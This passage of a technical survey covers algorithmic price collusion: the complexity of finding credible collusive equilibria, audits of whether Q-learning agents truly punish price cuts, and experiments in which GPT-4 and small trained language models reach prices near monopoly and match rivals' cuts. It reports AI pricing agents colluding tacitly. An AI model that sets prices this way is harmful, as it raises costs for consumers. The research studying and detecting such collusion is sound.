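$$\sum_e f_e=1,\qquad \sum_{e\text{ into }v} f_e=\sum_{e\text{ out of }v} f_e\ \text{ for every } v,\qquad \sum_e f_e\,r_i(e)\ge\max(x_i,v_i)\ \text{ for both firms}.$$

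With 450 unknowns, this is a trivial calculation for a laptop.

The same method works for any number of firms that take turns in a fixed order, but the graph soon becomes too large. It needs a vertex for each combination of rivals' prices that each firm can face when it moves. With 15 prices, three firms need 675 vertices, five need about 250,000, and ten need almost 400 billion. With many firms, writing down the game may be a bigger obstacle than solving it. The general algorithm is needed when firms can take irreversible steps, such as leaving the market or signing a permanent contract.

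In those cases, it is easier to prove that a market allows credible collusion than to prove that it doesn't. A certificate for one collusive equilibrium is enough to show that collusion is possible. A regulator who wants to show that it is impossible has to rule out every such equilibrium, and there is no known general way to do this with a short proof.

### Checking one program against rational rivals

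Sometimes we already know one agent's strategy. For example, a company might want to know how its own pricing program will fare against sensible competitors. *Rational verification* is the problem of deciding whether an agent with a fixed, finite-memory strategy, called Leader, gets a payoff above a given threshold whenever the other agents respond rationally. Their response is rational if, after every history, none of them can gain by deviating alone, given Leader's strategy. Leader's strategy doesn't have to be rational.

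Brice motivates this with a self-driving car that should reach its destination without killing anyone. If the car had to be safe even when all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger, the best strategy would be to stay in the garage. It is more useful to check that the car is safe among drivers who pursue their own goals.

In the running example, suppose that A is Leader and prices are high at the start:

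| A's fixed strategy | B's rational response | A's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always price low | Price low almost all the time | 1 |
| Always price high | Price low almost all the time | 0 |
| Copy B's current price | Price high almost all the time | 2 |
| Grim trigger | Always price high | 2 |

If the threshold is 1.9, copying and the grim trigger both pass, even though copying is not a credible threat between two firms that are free to change their minds. Rational verification treats A's program as a commitment, so A cannot call off a punishment that has become costly. This assumption is reasonable if a company installs a program and leaves it alone, but not if it overrides the program whenever profits fall.

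Brice and colleagues solve the rational verification problem by building Leader's memory into the game. The grim trigger has two memory states, so each market situation appears in two versions, one for before the first low price and one for after it. Leader has no choices left in the new game, and the question is whether every SPE gives Leader a payoff above the threshold. This is a threshold problem with yes and no swapped, so rational verification is coNP-complete. A no answer therefore has a short certificate, namely a rational response that leaves Leader at or below the threshold.

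The task is easier still if we know every agent's strategy. Brice and colleagues show that a computer can check in polynomial time whether finite-memory strategies form an SPE. It follows the planned play side by side with a play in which one agent deviates, and looks for a case where that agent gets a higher reward by deviating. This requires a complete description of every agent's program, which an outside investigator may not have.

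Leader's program passes rational verification at any threshold if the other agents have no rational response to it, for example because it puts them in the stopping game. It passes even if Leader earns nothing no matter what the other agents do. Brice calls this odd result "the temptation of chaos".

The repaired version, called *achaotic rational verification*, uses the smallest epsilon for which the other agents have an epsilon-SPE, and requires Leader to exceed the threshold in all such responses. The program that earns nothing would then fail at any threshold of zero or more. This version takes more work because the algorithm also has to find the smallest epsilon. Brice and colleagues prove that this number has a short description, so an algorithm can find it by asking a series of NP questions about whether an epsilon-SPE exists for a given epsilon. One more question then determines whether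 Leader can end up at or below the threshold. Achaotic rational verification is complete for P<sup>NP</sup>, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with the help of such questions.

### Where decidability ends

The NP-completeness result assumes that agents take turns, do not randomise and care about long-run averages. Other assumptions can make the threshold problem harder or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every game. In the table below, PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME is the class solvable in exponential time. NP lies within PSPACE, which lies within EXPTIME.

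| What agents care about | Equilibrium | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | SPE or epsilon-SPE without randomising | NP-complete |
| Long-run average | Weak SPE without randomising | NP-complete |
| Long-run average | Nash equilibrium without randomising, even with simultaneous moves | Decidable |
| Long-run average | Nash equilibrium or SPE with randomising, in games that may involve chance | Undecidable |
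| Discounted sum | Nash equilibrium or SPE | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |
| Never running out of a resource | Nash equilibrium or SPE | Undecidable |
| Reaching a target quickly | SPE | PSPACE-complete |
| A finite list of outcomes | SPE | EXPTIME-complete |

The results on Nash equilibria with long-run averages come from Ummels and Wojtczak. If agents may randomise, the threshold problem is undecidable even when they take turns and receive rewards only where play ends. It becomes decidable again if each agent's strategy may depend only on the current vertex. Brice reports that the problem is also undecidable for randomised SPEs in turn-taking games with chance events. These results assume that agents maximise their expected payoff. If each agent judges a gamble only by its worst possible result, or only by its best, the corresponding problem is NP-complete.

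Brice proved the result on weak SPEs in 2026 with a simpler certificate. A weak SPE just has to deter single deviations, so the certificate needs only one suitable play after each possible deviation and no punishing strategies.

Discounting creates a different difficulty. The *target discounted-sum problem* gives us two numbers $a$ and $b$, a discount factor $\delta$ and a target $t$. It asks whether some infinite sequence $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ of $a$'s and $b$'s satisfies

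$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\delta^k w_k=t.$$

We can try to build the sequence one term at a time, but the amount still needed may never repeat, so the search may never end. In 2025 Brice described whether an algorithm can solve this problem as a long-standing open question, and proved that an algorithm for the threshold problem with discounted payoffs would also solve this one.

Brice gives a procedure that eventually stops if the answer is no and runs forever if it is yes. It lists partial strategies of increasing length and discards those that already allow a profitable deviation, or whose payoffs can no longer fall within the bounds, stopping when none remain. The difficulty comes from requiring exact payoffs and exact equilibria. If we allow a small error, measured from the start of the game, a finite search is enough, because discounting makes everything after some period negligible.

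In an *energy game*, an agent wins if the running total of its rewards never falls below zero. Such a game could model firms that care only about avoiding bankruptcy. Brice shows that two agents' totals can act as the two counters of a simple computer that can run any program. An algorithm for the threshold problem could therefore decide whether any program halts, and no algorithm can do that. So the threshold problem can be undecidable for a model of price wars between two firms if the firms care about their cash reserves rather than average profit.

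Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2019) obtained the PSPACE result in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games*, for agents that try to reach a target set of vertices as quickly as possible. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues obtained the EXPTIME result in September 2026, in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*. Their agents compare a finite number of outcomes, such as permanently high prices, recurring price wars and permanently low prices. A finite automaton recognises the plays that lead to each outcome. The preferences can be quite arbitrary, and an agent may even prefer one outcome to a second and the second to the first.

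The threshold problem is harder with a few possible outcomes than with infinitely many possible averages, because automata can distinguish plays by complicated patterns that an average ignores. Bruyère and colleagues use this to make two players simulate a computation together, with preferences that penalize false statements about its steps. The problem is EXPTIME-complete even with only two players, and also when each player has only three possible outcomes.

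### When firms set prices simultaneously

In most pricing experiments, the firms set prices at the same time. If they face the same table of profits in every period, the perfect folk theorem applies directly. For two firms with 15 prices each, the table has 225 entries. One linear program finds each firm's adversarial value, and another checks whether some mixture of the entries meets the bounds. Firms A and B still have adversarial values of 1 when they move at the same time, so both can credibly average 2.

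Adversarial values can be hard to compute with three or more firms, but they are easy to find in many ordinary markets. If rivals hurt a firm most by charging their lowest price, the firm's adversarial value is what it earns from its best reply to that price.

The problem is much harder if the situation changes from one period to the next, for example because firms have limited stock or build up loyal customers. The market is then a game on a graph with simultaneous moves. Such games are difficult to analyse even when there are only two players and one's gain is the other's loss. It took a series of results just to prove that these two-player games have a value, as *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) recounts, and *The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games* (2014) describes the general class as notoriously difficult for algorithms.

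An early result concerned a game called the Big Match. In each round, player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to guess it, earning 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The first time player 1 guesses 1, the result of that round repeats forever. Player 1 can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as it likes, but no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2. If player 1 were punishing player 2, there would therefore be no harshest punishment, because a slightly harsher one would always be available. The theorem about fixed points of the negotiation function relies on the existence of a harshest punishment, so its proof does not carry over to these games.

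Some results for turn-taking games carry over to games with simultaneous moves, because taking turns is the special case in which only one agent has a choice at each moment. The threshold problem for SPEs is therefore at least NP-hard without randomising, and undecidable with randomising and chance events. Ummels and Wojtczak's algorithm for strategies without randomising allows simultaneous moves but does not test whether threats are credible. Brice and colleagues' algorithm does test this, but only when agents take turns. Neither algorithm establishes whether the threshold problem is decidable for SPEs without randomising when agents move simultaneously on a graph.

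## Whether Q-learning agents punish in a way that deters

Firms may not learn to collude even in a market where credible collusion is possible. The theory's third premise is that each agent keeps acting in its own interest after a departure, but a program that learns by trial and error may not. Economists have tested this most thoroughly on Q-learning agents, which often reach high prices in simulated markets and respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists disagree about whether this response is a credible punishment, and some doubt that it is a punishment at all.

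### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. In a pricing game, the state is usually the pair of prices that the firms charged last period, and the action is the agent's next price. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted profit from choosing price $a$ in state $s$ and the best prices afterwards. When the agent has charged $a$ in state $s$, earned a profit $\pi$ and reached state $s'$, it updates that one entry:

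$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in the square brackets. Suppose the old entry is 5, the agent earns 0.34, and the highest entry in the new state's row is 5.2. If $\delta=0.95$, the new estimate is $0.34+0.95\times5.2=5.28$, and with $\alpha=0.15$ the entry rises to about 5.04. The other entries do not change, so the agent learns nothing about the prices it did not charge.

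The agent explores by picking a price at random with a probability that starts at one and shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry in the current row. Once the random choices have stopped and the highest entries no longer change, the agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last period's prices. A researcher can then switch off learning and exploration, which leaves a *frozen policy*. A single agent in an unchanging environment will find the best rule if it explores enough, but this guarantee does not extend to two agents that learn at the same time.

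### The 2020 experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning agents in a market where they set prices simultaneously. Each could choose among 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, with a unit cost of 1. The one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price of about 1.93 would have raised both firms' profits by 51%. Each agent's table had 225 rows, one for each pair of prices, and 3,375 entries.

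The discount factor was 0.95. A grim trigger could have sustained monopoly prices in this market at any discount factor above about 0.4, so credible collusion was possible. The agents still had to learn to collude without communicating or knowing anything about demand.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They stopped a session when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more. They measured profits on a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 1 is monopoly. The average was between 0.7 and 0.9 across all their settings, and 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely.

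Calvano and colleagues also ran a *forced-deviation test*, because high profits alone would not have shown that the agents were punishing each other. They made one agent undercut its rival for a single period, choosing the price with the highest immediate profit, and then let it return to its learned policy. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the undercutting agent earned a lower discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

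Other results supported the same conclusion. Agents without any memory of past prices, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than in the one-shot equilibrium. Less patient agents also earned less, and average profits fell to 0.16 on the scale at a discount factor of 0.35. Profits tended to be higher in settings where rivals responded more harshly to a price cut. This is substantial evidence that memory and patience matter, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

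### When one price cut loses money but a longer plan pays

Calvano and colleagues also checked how close the agents came to equilibrium. In 50.5% of sessions, both agents played a best reply to each other on the path of play, meaning in the states they actually visit. The average loss from not playing a best reply there was only 0.2%. The agents very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues concluded from the small losses on the path that even a very smart opponent would have little scope to exploit the trained agents.

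Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this in October 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for two million periods each, froze their policies and repeated the forced-deviation test. The results closely matched those from 2020. The rival cut its price in 99% of pairs, and the forced one-period cut lost money in 92%.

They then calculated each agent's best reply to its partner. Because a frozen partner responds to each pair of prices in a fixed way, they could find the best reply exactly by dynamic programming over 225 states. On average, the best reply raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

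Both results can hold because the forced-deviation test returns the agent to its old policy after one period. Suppose A and B each earn 2 per period at the high price. If A undercuts B, it earns 3 once, and its learned policy then leads it through two periods of price war with no profit before it earns 2 again, so the deviation loses money. But suppose that right after the cut, A could choose a different price that earns it 2 in that period and leads B to restore the high price, so that A keeps earning 2. Cutting the price and then choosing this other price earns A one unit more than never cutting, and A can repeat this as often as it likes.

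In this example, A's policy looks optimal if we test only single departures from the path, because its mistake is in a state it does not normally visit. With discounting, checking single departures establishes subgame perfection only if we check them after every history. For agents that remember one period, this means checking all 225 states, while a session that has settled on constant prices visits only one of them.

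The high share of best replies in the 2020 experiment probably reflects how they were tested. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret Calvano and colleagues' method as testing a single departure, after which the agent returns to its learned policy. The 2020 description fits this interpretation because it refers to solving a system of linear equations. Evaluating a fixed policy is a linear problem, unlike finding the best plan. If this interpretation is right, 50.5% is the share of sessions that pass a test weaker than Nash equilibrium.

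The agent that undercuts also causes some of its own losses. In the 2020 experiment, it set a low price in the period after the forced cut, although its rival's price was still high when it undercut. An agent following the best plan doesn't have to do this. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that such self-punishment can sustain high prices by itself, among agents whose strategies do not depend on their rivals' actions.

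The forced-deviation test would be even less informative for agents that care only about long-run average rewards, because a single price cut followed by a return to the old prices cannot change that average.

The size of the available gain depends partly on how long the agents train. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the one-period price cut lost money in all five, and the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and longer exploration might reduce the gain further. Still, an agent that can raise its profit by a tenth is far from playing a best reply, so the third premise fails for these agents even though their responses deter the one-period price cut.

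### Price rises and the return to high prices

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars follow when one agent raises its price, just as they do when one cuts it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period. In 94% of pairs the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after a cut.

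Human cartels are not known to punish a member for charging too much, but a credible punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the planned price, up or down. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing price rises can be part of an equilibrium. They also found pairs of agents that settled on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and punished departures from them. The folk theorem allows this too, since threats can hold firms below competitive profits. The agents' response to price rises therefore doesn't rule out punishment, but it suggests that they have not learned anything specific about undercutting.

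The return to high prices can also be interpreted in two ways. In 92% of the 2020 sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every one of the 225 states. Calvano and colleagues took this to mean that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found nearly the same share, 89%, but argued that the return is no evidence of a rule that detects and punishes undercutting, because if every state leads back to the same prices, they will return after any disturbance.

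The researchers repeated the test with tables filled with random numbers to see how much of this comes from training. Two frozen policies that remember one period must eventually repeat a cycle of prices, and the random pairs returned to their original prices in 70% of trials. The trained pairs returned in 99% and took about 5 periods instead of 14. Training thus makes the return faster and more reliable, but prices can drop and then return without any learning.

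This also weakens another argument from 2020. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further than the cut. Calvano and colleagues thought this would be hard to explain if the pair were simply a stable system returning to its resting point. But a Q-table can prescribe very different prices in neighbouring states, so even a tiny change can move prices a long way before they return.

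Firms can return to high prices from every state and still pose a credible threat. In a market with two prices, a firm playing *win-stay, lose-shift* prices high if both firms charged the same price last period and low if they charged different prices. After one firm undercuts, both price low for one period and then high again. Every state leads back to high prices, and in a two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market this strategy is subgame-perfect at any discount factor above about 0.27. The calculation of the best plan is therefore much stronger evidence against deterrence than the return to high prices.

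### Agents with new partners

A punishment strategy that an agent learned with one partner might also work against others. Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-matching trained agents from different sessions. They turned off random exploration but let the agents keep learning. Profits fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 on their scale, then recovered to somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

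Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn re-matched trained agents with new partners, with learning switched off, in a version of the market with 20 prices. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices fell to the one-shot equilibrium on average, which Eschenbaum and co-authors attributed to overfitting, meaning that each policy suited only the partner it had trained with. High prices survived re-matching much better when each agent could see only its own last price. Such an agent cannot respond to its rival's price, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain this result.

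Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also re-matched their own frozen agents, which reduced their collusion index from 0.669 to 0.134. The index places the average price between the one-shot equilibrium (0) and monopoly (1).

Some of this drop would occur even if the agents did punish departures, because two firms playing grim trigger at different prices would each treat the other's price as a departure and punish it. But the index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the agents also lacked a shared way of returning to that price. Re-matching shows that their coordination depends on the original pairing, but it does not show whether an agent could gain by departing while still matched with its original partner.

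In another test, each agent faced a hand-written grim trigger that started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium price if the agent undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it, and they never re-established cooperation. This was partly because agents whose own pairs had settled on other prices started in a state they had rarely seen. Still, the result shows that most agents had not learned a general rule of cooperating with a rival that punishes.

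The agents' tables could have represented effective punishment strategies, but the agents did not learn them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a forgiving punishment strategy and a grim trigger by hand in tables of exactly the same size, and both worked as intended.

### Why the agents miss the better plan

The agents explore less and less as their prices settle. They then visit only a few states, and their value estimates for the others depend on early experience, when the rival was still choosing prices almost at random. An agent might need to try several unusual prices in a row to discover a profitable plan, but by then it rarely tries even one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable.

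They suggest that the result resembles a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each agent's beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere. If too little exploration is the cause, coordination should weaken when agents have more prices to explore in the same training time. In their simulations, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that high prices can persist because firms never learn that undercutting would pay. Suppose that all Q-table entries start at zero and that every price earns a positive profit. If the firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, the entry for that price becomes positive while the others stay at zero, so each firm keeps charging it. No firm has punished another, and the outcome is generally not an equilibrium.

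The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the price the firms end up charging depends on chance. The proof gives a minimum probability based on this one lucky sequence of choices, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is common. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that produce a grim trigger, which is subgame-perfect if the firms are patient enough. Q-learning can therefore lead to high prices with or without a credible threat of punishment.

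Calvano and colleagues accept that distinction. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they call high prices spurious if the algorithms reach them even where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium, and examine how this depends on exploration. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), they argued that agents that explore at random, like those in the 2020 experiment, learn genuinely collusive strategies. The audit of frozen policies supports the more limited claim that the agents' responses deter a one-period price cut, although most agents could still gain by following a better plan.

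### Two prices, where every equilibrium is known

Den Boer and colleagues gave agents only two prices, which leaves 256 possible pairs of strategies that remember one period, whereas with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits, too many to list. They found every equilibrium among the 256 pairs, then ran 1,000 simulations to see which ones Q-learning agents reached. They took the two prices, the one-shot equilibrium price and the monopoly price, from the 2020 market and kept its discount factor of 0.95.

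| What the pair learned | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both play win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both play grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always price low | 3.6% |
| Strategies that are not an equilibrium | 53% |

About 43% of the pairs learned a credible threat, but both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a large share of the high prices had some other cause. Den Boer and colleagues are right to stress that the agents do not learn to collude systematically. Still, 43% is far too many to dismiss, and it shows that trial and error can produce subgame-perfect punishment when there are few prices to explore.

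Other simple experiments also find punishment. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the Q-learning agents converge to punishing a deviation for exactly one period. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), the agents take turns, as firms A and B do, and can reach collusive equilibria when there are few prices. With more prices, they increasingly end up in cycles that treat the two firms differently. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* reports that agents with four prices almost always respond to a deviation with a price cut and then return to high prices. This is the same pattern as in the 2020 experiment, so it does not establish that the threat is credible.

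Den Boer and colleagues also show that strategies that are not an equilibrium can produce the pattern. In their two-price example, one firm cuts its price, both then price low for one period, and both return to the high price. The firm that cut its price loses money, but the other firm could undercut forever without provoking any response. Testing both firms would catch this mistake but would still miss profitable plans that take several steps.

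### How long learning takes

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that firms would benefit from a credible threat even when Q-learning agents learn one. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of total discounted profits, while learning in the 2020 experiment took at least 400,000 periods. A firm that discounts future profits this heavily would hardly care about the high prices its agent eventually reaches.

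This objection depends on discounting. With long-run averages, profits during the learning phase don't count, however long it lasts. But 850,000 periods of five minutes each add up to about eight years, and few markets stay the same for that long. Firms could train their agents in a simulation first, though the re-matching results suggest that little of what the agents learned would carry over to a different rival.

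A firm may also earn more by switching to another algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard method that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned more and does not track the rival's prices. They scored total discounted profits on a scale from 0 (the one-shot equilibrium) to 1 (monopoly). At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning agents scored 0.49 each. When one firm switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26. So the firms' decisions to use Q-learning may not be an equilibrium, even if the two trained policies are in equilibrium with each other.

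In the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, den Boer and colleagues add that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. They think this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. The firms need not have the same costs, however. Calvano and colleagues still found average profits of 0.71 on their scale when one firm's unit cost was a quarter of the other's. Average profits fell further, to below 0.6, when a firm entered and left the market at random. Fewer than 10% of those sessions passed their equilibrium test, and undercutting for even a single period was often profitable.

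## Whether language-model agents punish

Q-learning agents start with an empty table and need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has already learned from a vast amount of text, probably including accounts of price wars and cartels. A firm can instruct one with a few sentences, called a prompt. From the start, such an agent might expect its rival to retaliate and might be ready to retaliate itself.

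### High prices within 300 periods

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its unit cost, a ceiling on sensible prices, and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits over the last 100 periods. The model has no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote plans and insights, which it received in the next period.

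The prompt told each agent to maximise its user's profit in the long run, which is close to the theory's first premise. It did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was also a program.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One added an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that a firm usually sells more if it undercuts its competitor. Both led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The link between lower prices and higher sales was not new information to GPT-4, so the second version probably just shifted the agents' attention to it.

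Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the one-shot equilibrium price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the one-shot equilibrium price. The wording of the prompt thus affected prices in both studies, but only Fish and colleagues found high prices under both prompts.

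### Signs of punishment in prices and plans

In the first of two tests for punishment, Fish and colleagues predicted each agent's price from both firms' prices in the previous period. When the rival's last price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was on average about 1 cent lower with the first prompt and about 0.2 cents lower with the second. They describe this pattern as consistent with a reward–punishment scheme.

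GPT-4's tendency to follow its rival's prices is also consistent with having no punishment scheme. In this market, a firm that maximises only its current profit would lower its price by about 4 cents if it expected its rival to charge 10 cents less. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) told gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, that only the current period counted. Its prices followed the rival's twice as closely as GPT-4's had, although an agent with that goal has no reason to punish.

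The second approach used the agents' written plans. Of the plans' 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

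This is good evidence that the plans influence the prices, and that fear of a price war helps keep prices up. But two agents might both avoid cutting their prices because each expects retaliation that the other would not carry out. Finding out whether an agent would retaliate requires cutting its rival's price and observing how it responds.

### An audit that forces one agent to cheat

In October 2026, Tran and Yu copied a running market, including both agents' histories and notes, and made one agent cut its price for a single period in the copy. The original and the copy then continued side by side. Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and one is made to charge 1.63 in the copy. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full.

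Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two markets could diverge even without a price cut. Tran and Yu therefore give both markets the same random seeds, so that the agents make the same choices until the cut changes their inputs. Without a cut, two copies gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls when the researchers ran the models themselves, but in 23–45% of calls when they used OpenAI's service. The lower match rate adds noise to the OpenAI results but does not bias them.

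They count a rival's response to a price cut as punishment only if the cut is unprofitable and the rival lowers its price by significantly more than a firm that maximises only its current profit would. Such a firm would match between 29% and 44% of the cut, depending on the prices.

The audit has three further controls:

- Agents that care only about the current period show what prices and responses look like without any strategic motive.
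- Multiplying all costs and prices by ten should leave every equilibrium unchanged relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. If the agents' relative prices move, they are following a rule about particular numbers.
- Agents that are known to punish show whether the test works. Q-learning agents cut their prices by 1.3 times the original cut, and a language model with instructions to punish cut its price by 1.7 times as much. The cheating firm lost money in both cases.

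This design is much more informative than correlations between prices. But like the forced-deviation test on Q-learning agents, it covers only one-period price cuts, so a rival may still be able to exploit an agent that passes by deviating for longer.

### What training teaches

Tran and Yu first studied what small language models learn from playing the pricing game. They mainly used Qwen3-0.6B, a freely available model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged far more than the monopoly price, did not respond to its rival, and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit (the profit per period in the one-shot equilibrium).

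Their usual training method, GRPO, runs sessions of 16 periods in groups of eight. It raises the probability of a price that led to higher profits than the group's average for that period, counting later profits at a discount factor of 0.9. If the model chooses the same price in all eight sessions, it learns nothing from them.

They trained the model against three different rivals, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, as if two competing firms had bought the same product:

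| Rival in training | What the model learned | Price when paired with its copy | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed markup to cost | Near the one-shot equilibrium | None |
| A rival that copies its last price | Keep the price high | Twice its cost | None |
| A rival that keeps cheating | Copy the rival's last price | Twice its cost in seven of nine runs | Full match |

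The fixed markup was 0.50, close to the equilibrium markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the equilibrium markup had risen to 4.73. The model had learned to add a markup that worked in training, but had not learned to respond to its rival.

The model learned from playing against the copying rival that undercutting is unprofitable, but it did not learn to punish undercutting. A rival that only copies never cuts its price first, so the model never had to respond to a cut. When paired with a copy of itself, the model earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither firm deterred the other from undercutting, since either could have gained by cutting its price by 10%. This happened in all three training runs.

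The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half the periods. The model learned to match these cuts because the rival kept returning to the monopoly price, which made matching immediately profitable. Two copies of this model charged the same price as two copies of the deterred model and earned almost the same profits, so an observer could not have distinguished the pairs by their prices. But the copies that had learned to match cuts responded to one, and in four of nine training runs the cut lost money.

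Enforcement was weak, and in two of the four runs the loss was small. The copies' price of twice their cost was slightly above the monopoly price, so a cut of up to 5% could be profitable even if the rival matched it. Cuts of 20% lost money. In three other runs the copies held the high price but a 10% cut was profitable, and in the remaining two their prices fell to cost or below.

A 10% cut is close to the dividing line, as a short calculation shows. If both firms copy each other's last price, they take turns being the cheaper one after a cut. The firm that cut first gains 0.395 of a competitive profit in one period, loses 0.434 in the next, and so on. With a discount factor $\delta$, the cut is worth

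$$\frac{0.395-0.434\,\delta}{1-\delta^2},$$

which is negative only if $\delta$ is above 0.91. At 0.95 it is −0.18. However, Tran and Yu added up profits over only nine periods, five with a gain and four with a loss, which gives +0.20. A pair that passes a cut back and forth forever can therefore fail their test even though the cut would lose money in the long run.

As in the market of firms A and B, copying a rival's price cut is not a credible threat here, because a firm patient enough to be deterred from cutting would also do better to ignore its rival's cut. These agents match cuts because training rewarded doing so, even though it is not in their interest when they face a copy of themselves. The third premise therefore fails for them even in the runs where they enforce high prices.

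Nine runs are too few to say how common such enforcement is, since the 95% confidence interval for four out of nine is 14% to 79%. With larger Qwen3 models and a small Llama model, three of nine pairs enforced a high price. With PPO, another common training method, all three pairs did, although one failed when Tran and Yu repeated the test.

### The price war that the models did not try

If the model answered a cheat with a price at least 0.1 below both the rival's cheating price and the one-shot equilibrium price, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. This price war was costly when it happened, but a model that used it would have earned about 5% more over a session than one that matched the rival's price.

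No language model learned unaided to respond to a cheat with a price war. In each of the nine main runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. A price war early in a session would have brought a clear reward, but the model tried it too rarely to learn this. Increasing model size alone does not seem to solve the problem, since untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters started a price war in at most 1.5% of their responses.

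Tabular Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With an amount closer to what the language models had, they learned it in only one of 50 runs. Q-learning agents that play each other also miss profitable plans because they stop exploring. A language model may never explore at all, because it starts with strong assumptions about which prices are plausible.

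Matching is easier to discover because the model only has to copy the rival's last price, which appears in the prompt. Tran and Yu tested this by adding the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, a price low enough to count as a price war. Of 19 trained models, 16 opened at exactly that price in almost every session, before their rival had done anything.

Tran and Yu also replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cheat with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war. The model learned the price war in all four runs, and by the end it made up 30–58% of the model's own responses. But two copies of the model used it against a 10% cut from their usual price in only one of the four runs. In the other three, they used it mainly after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session, the situations in which it had appeared in training. A model can therefore learn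 to punish without learning a general rule about when to do so.

### GPT-5.2 matches price cuts

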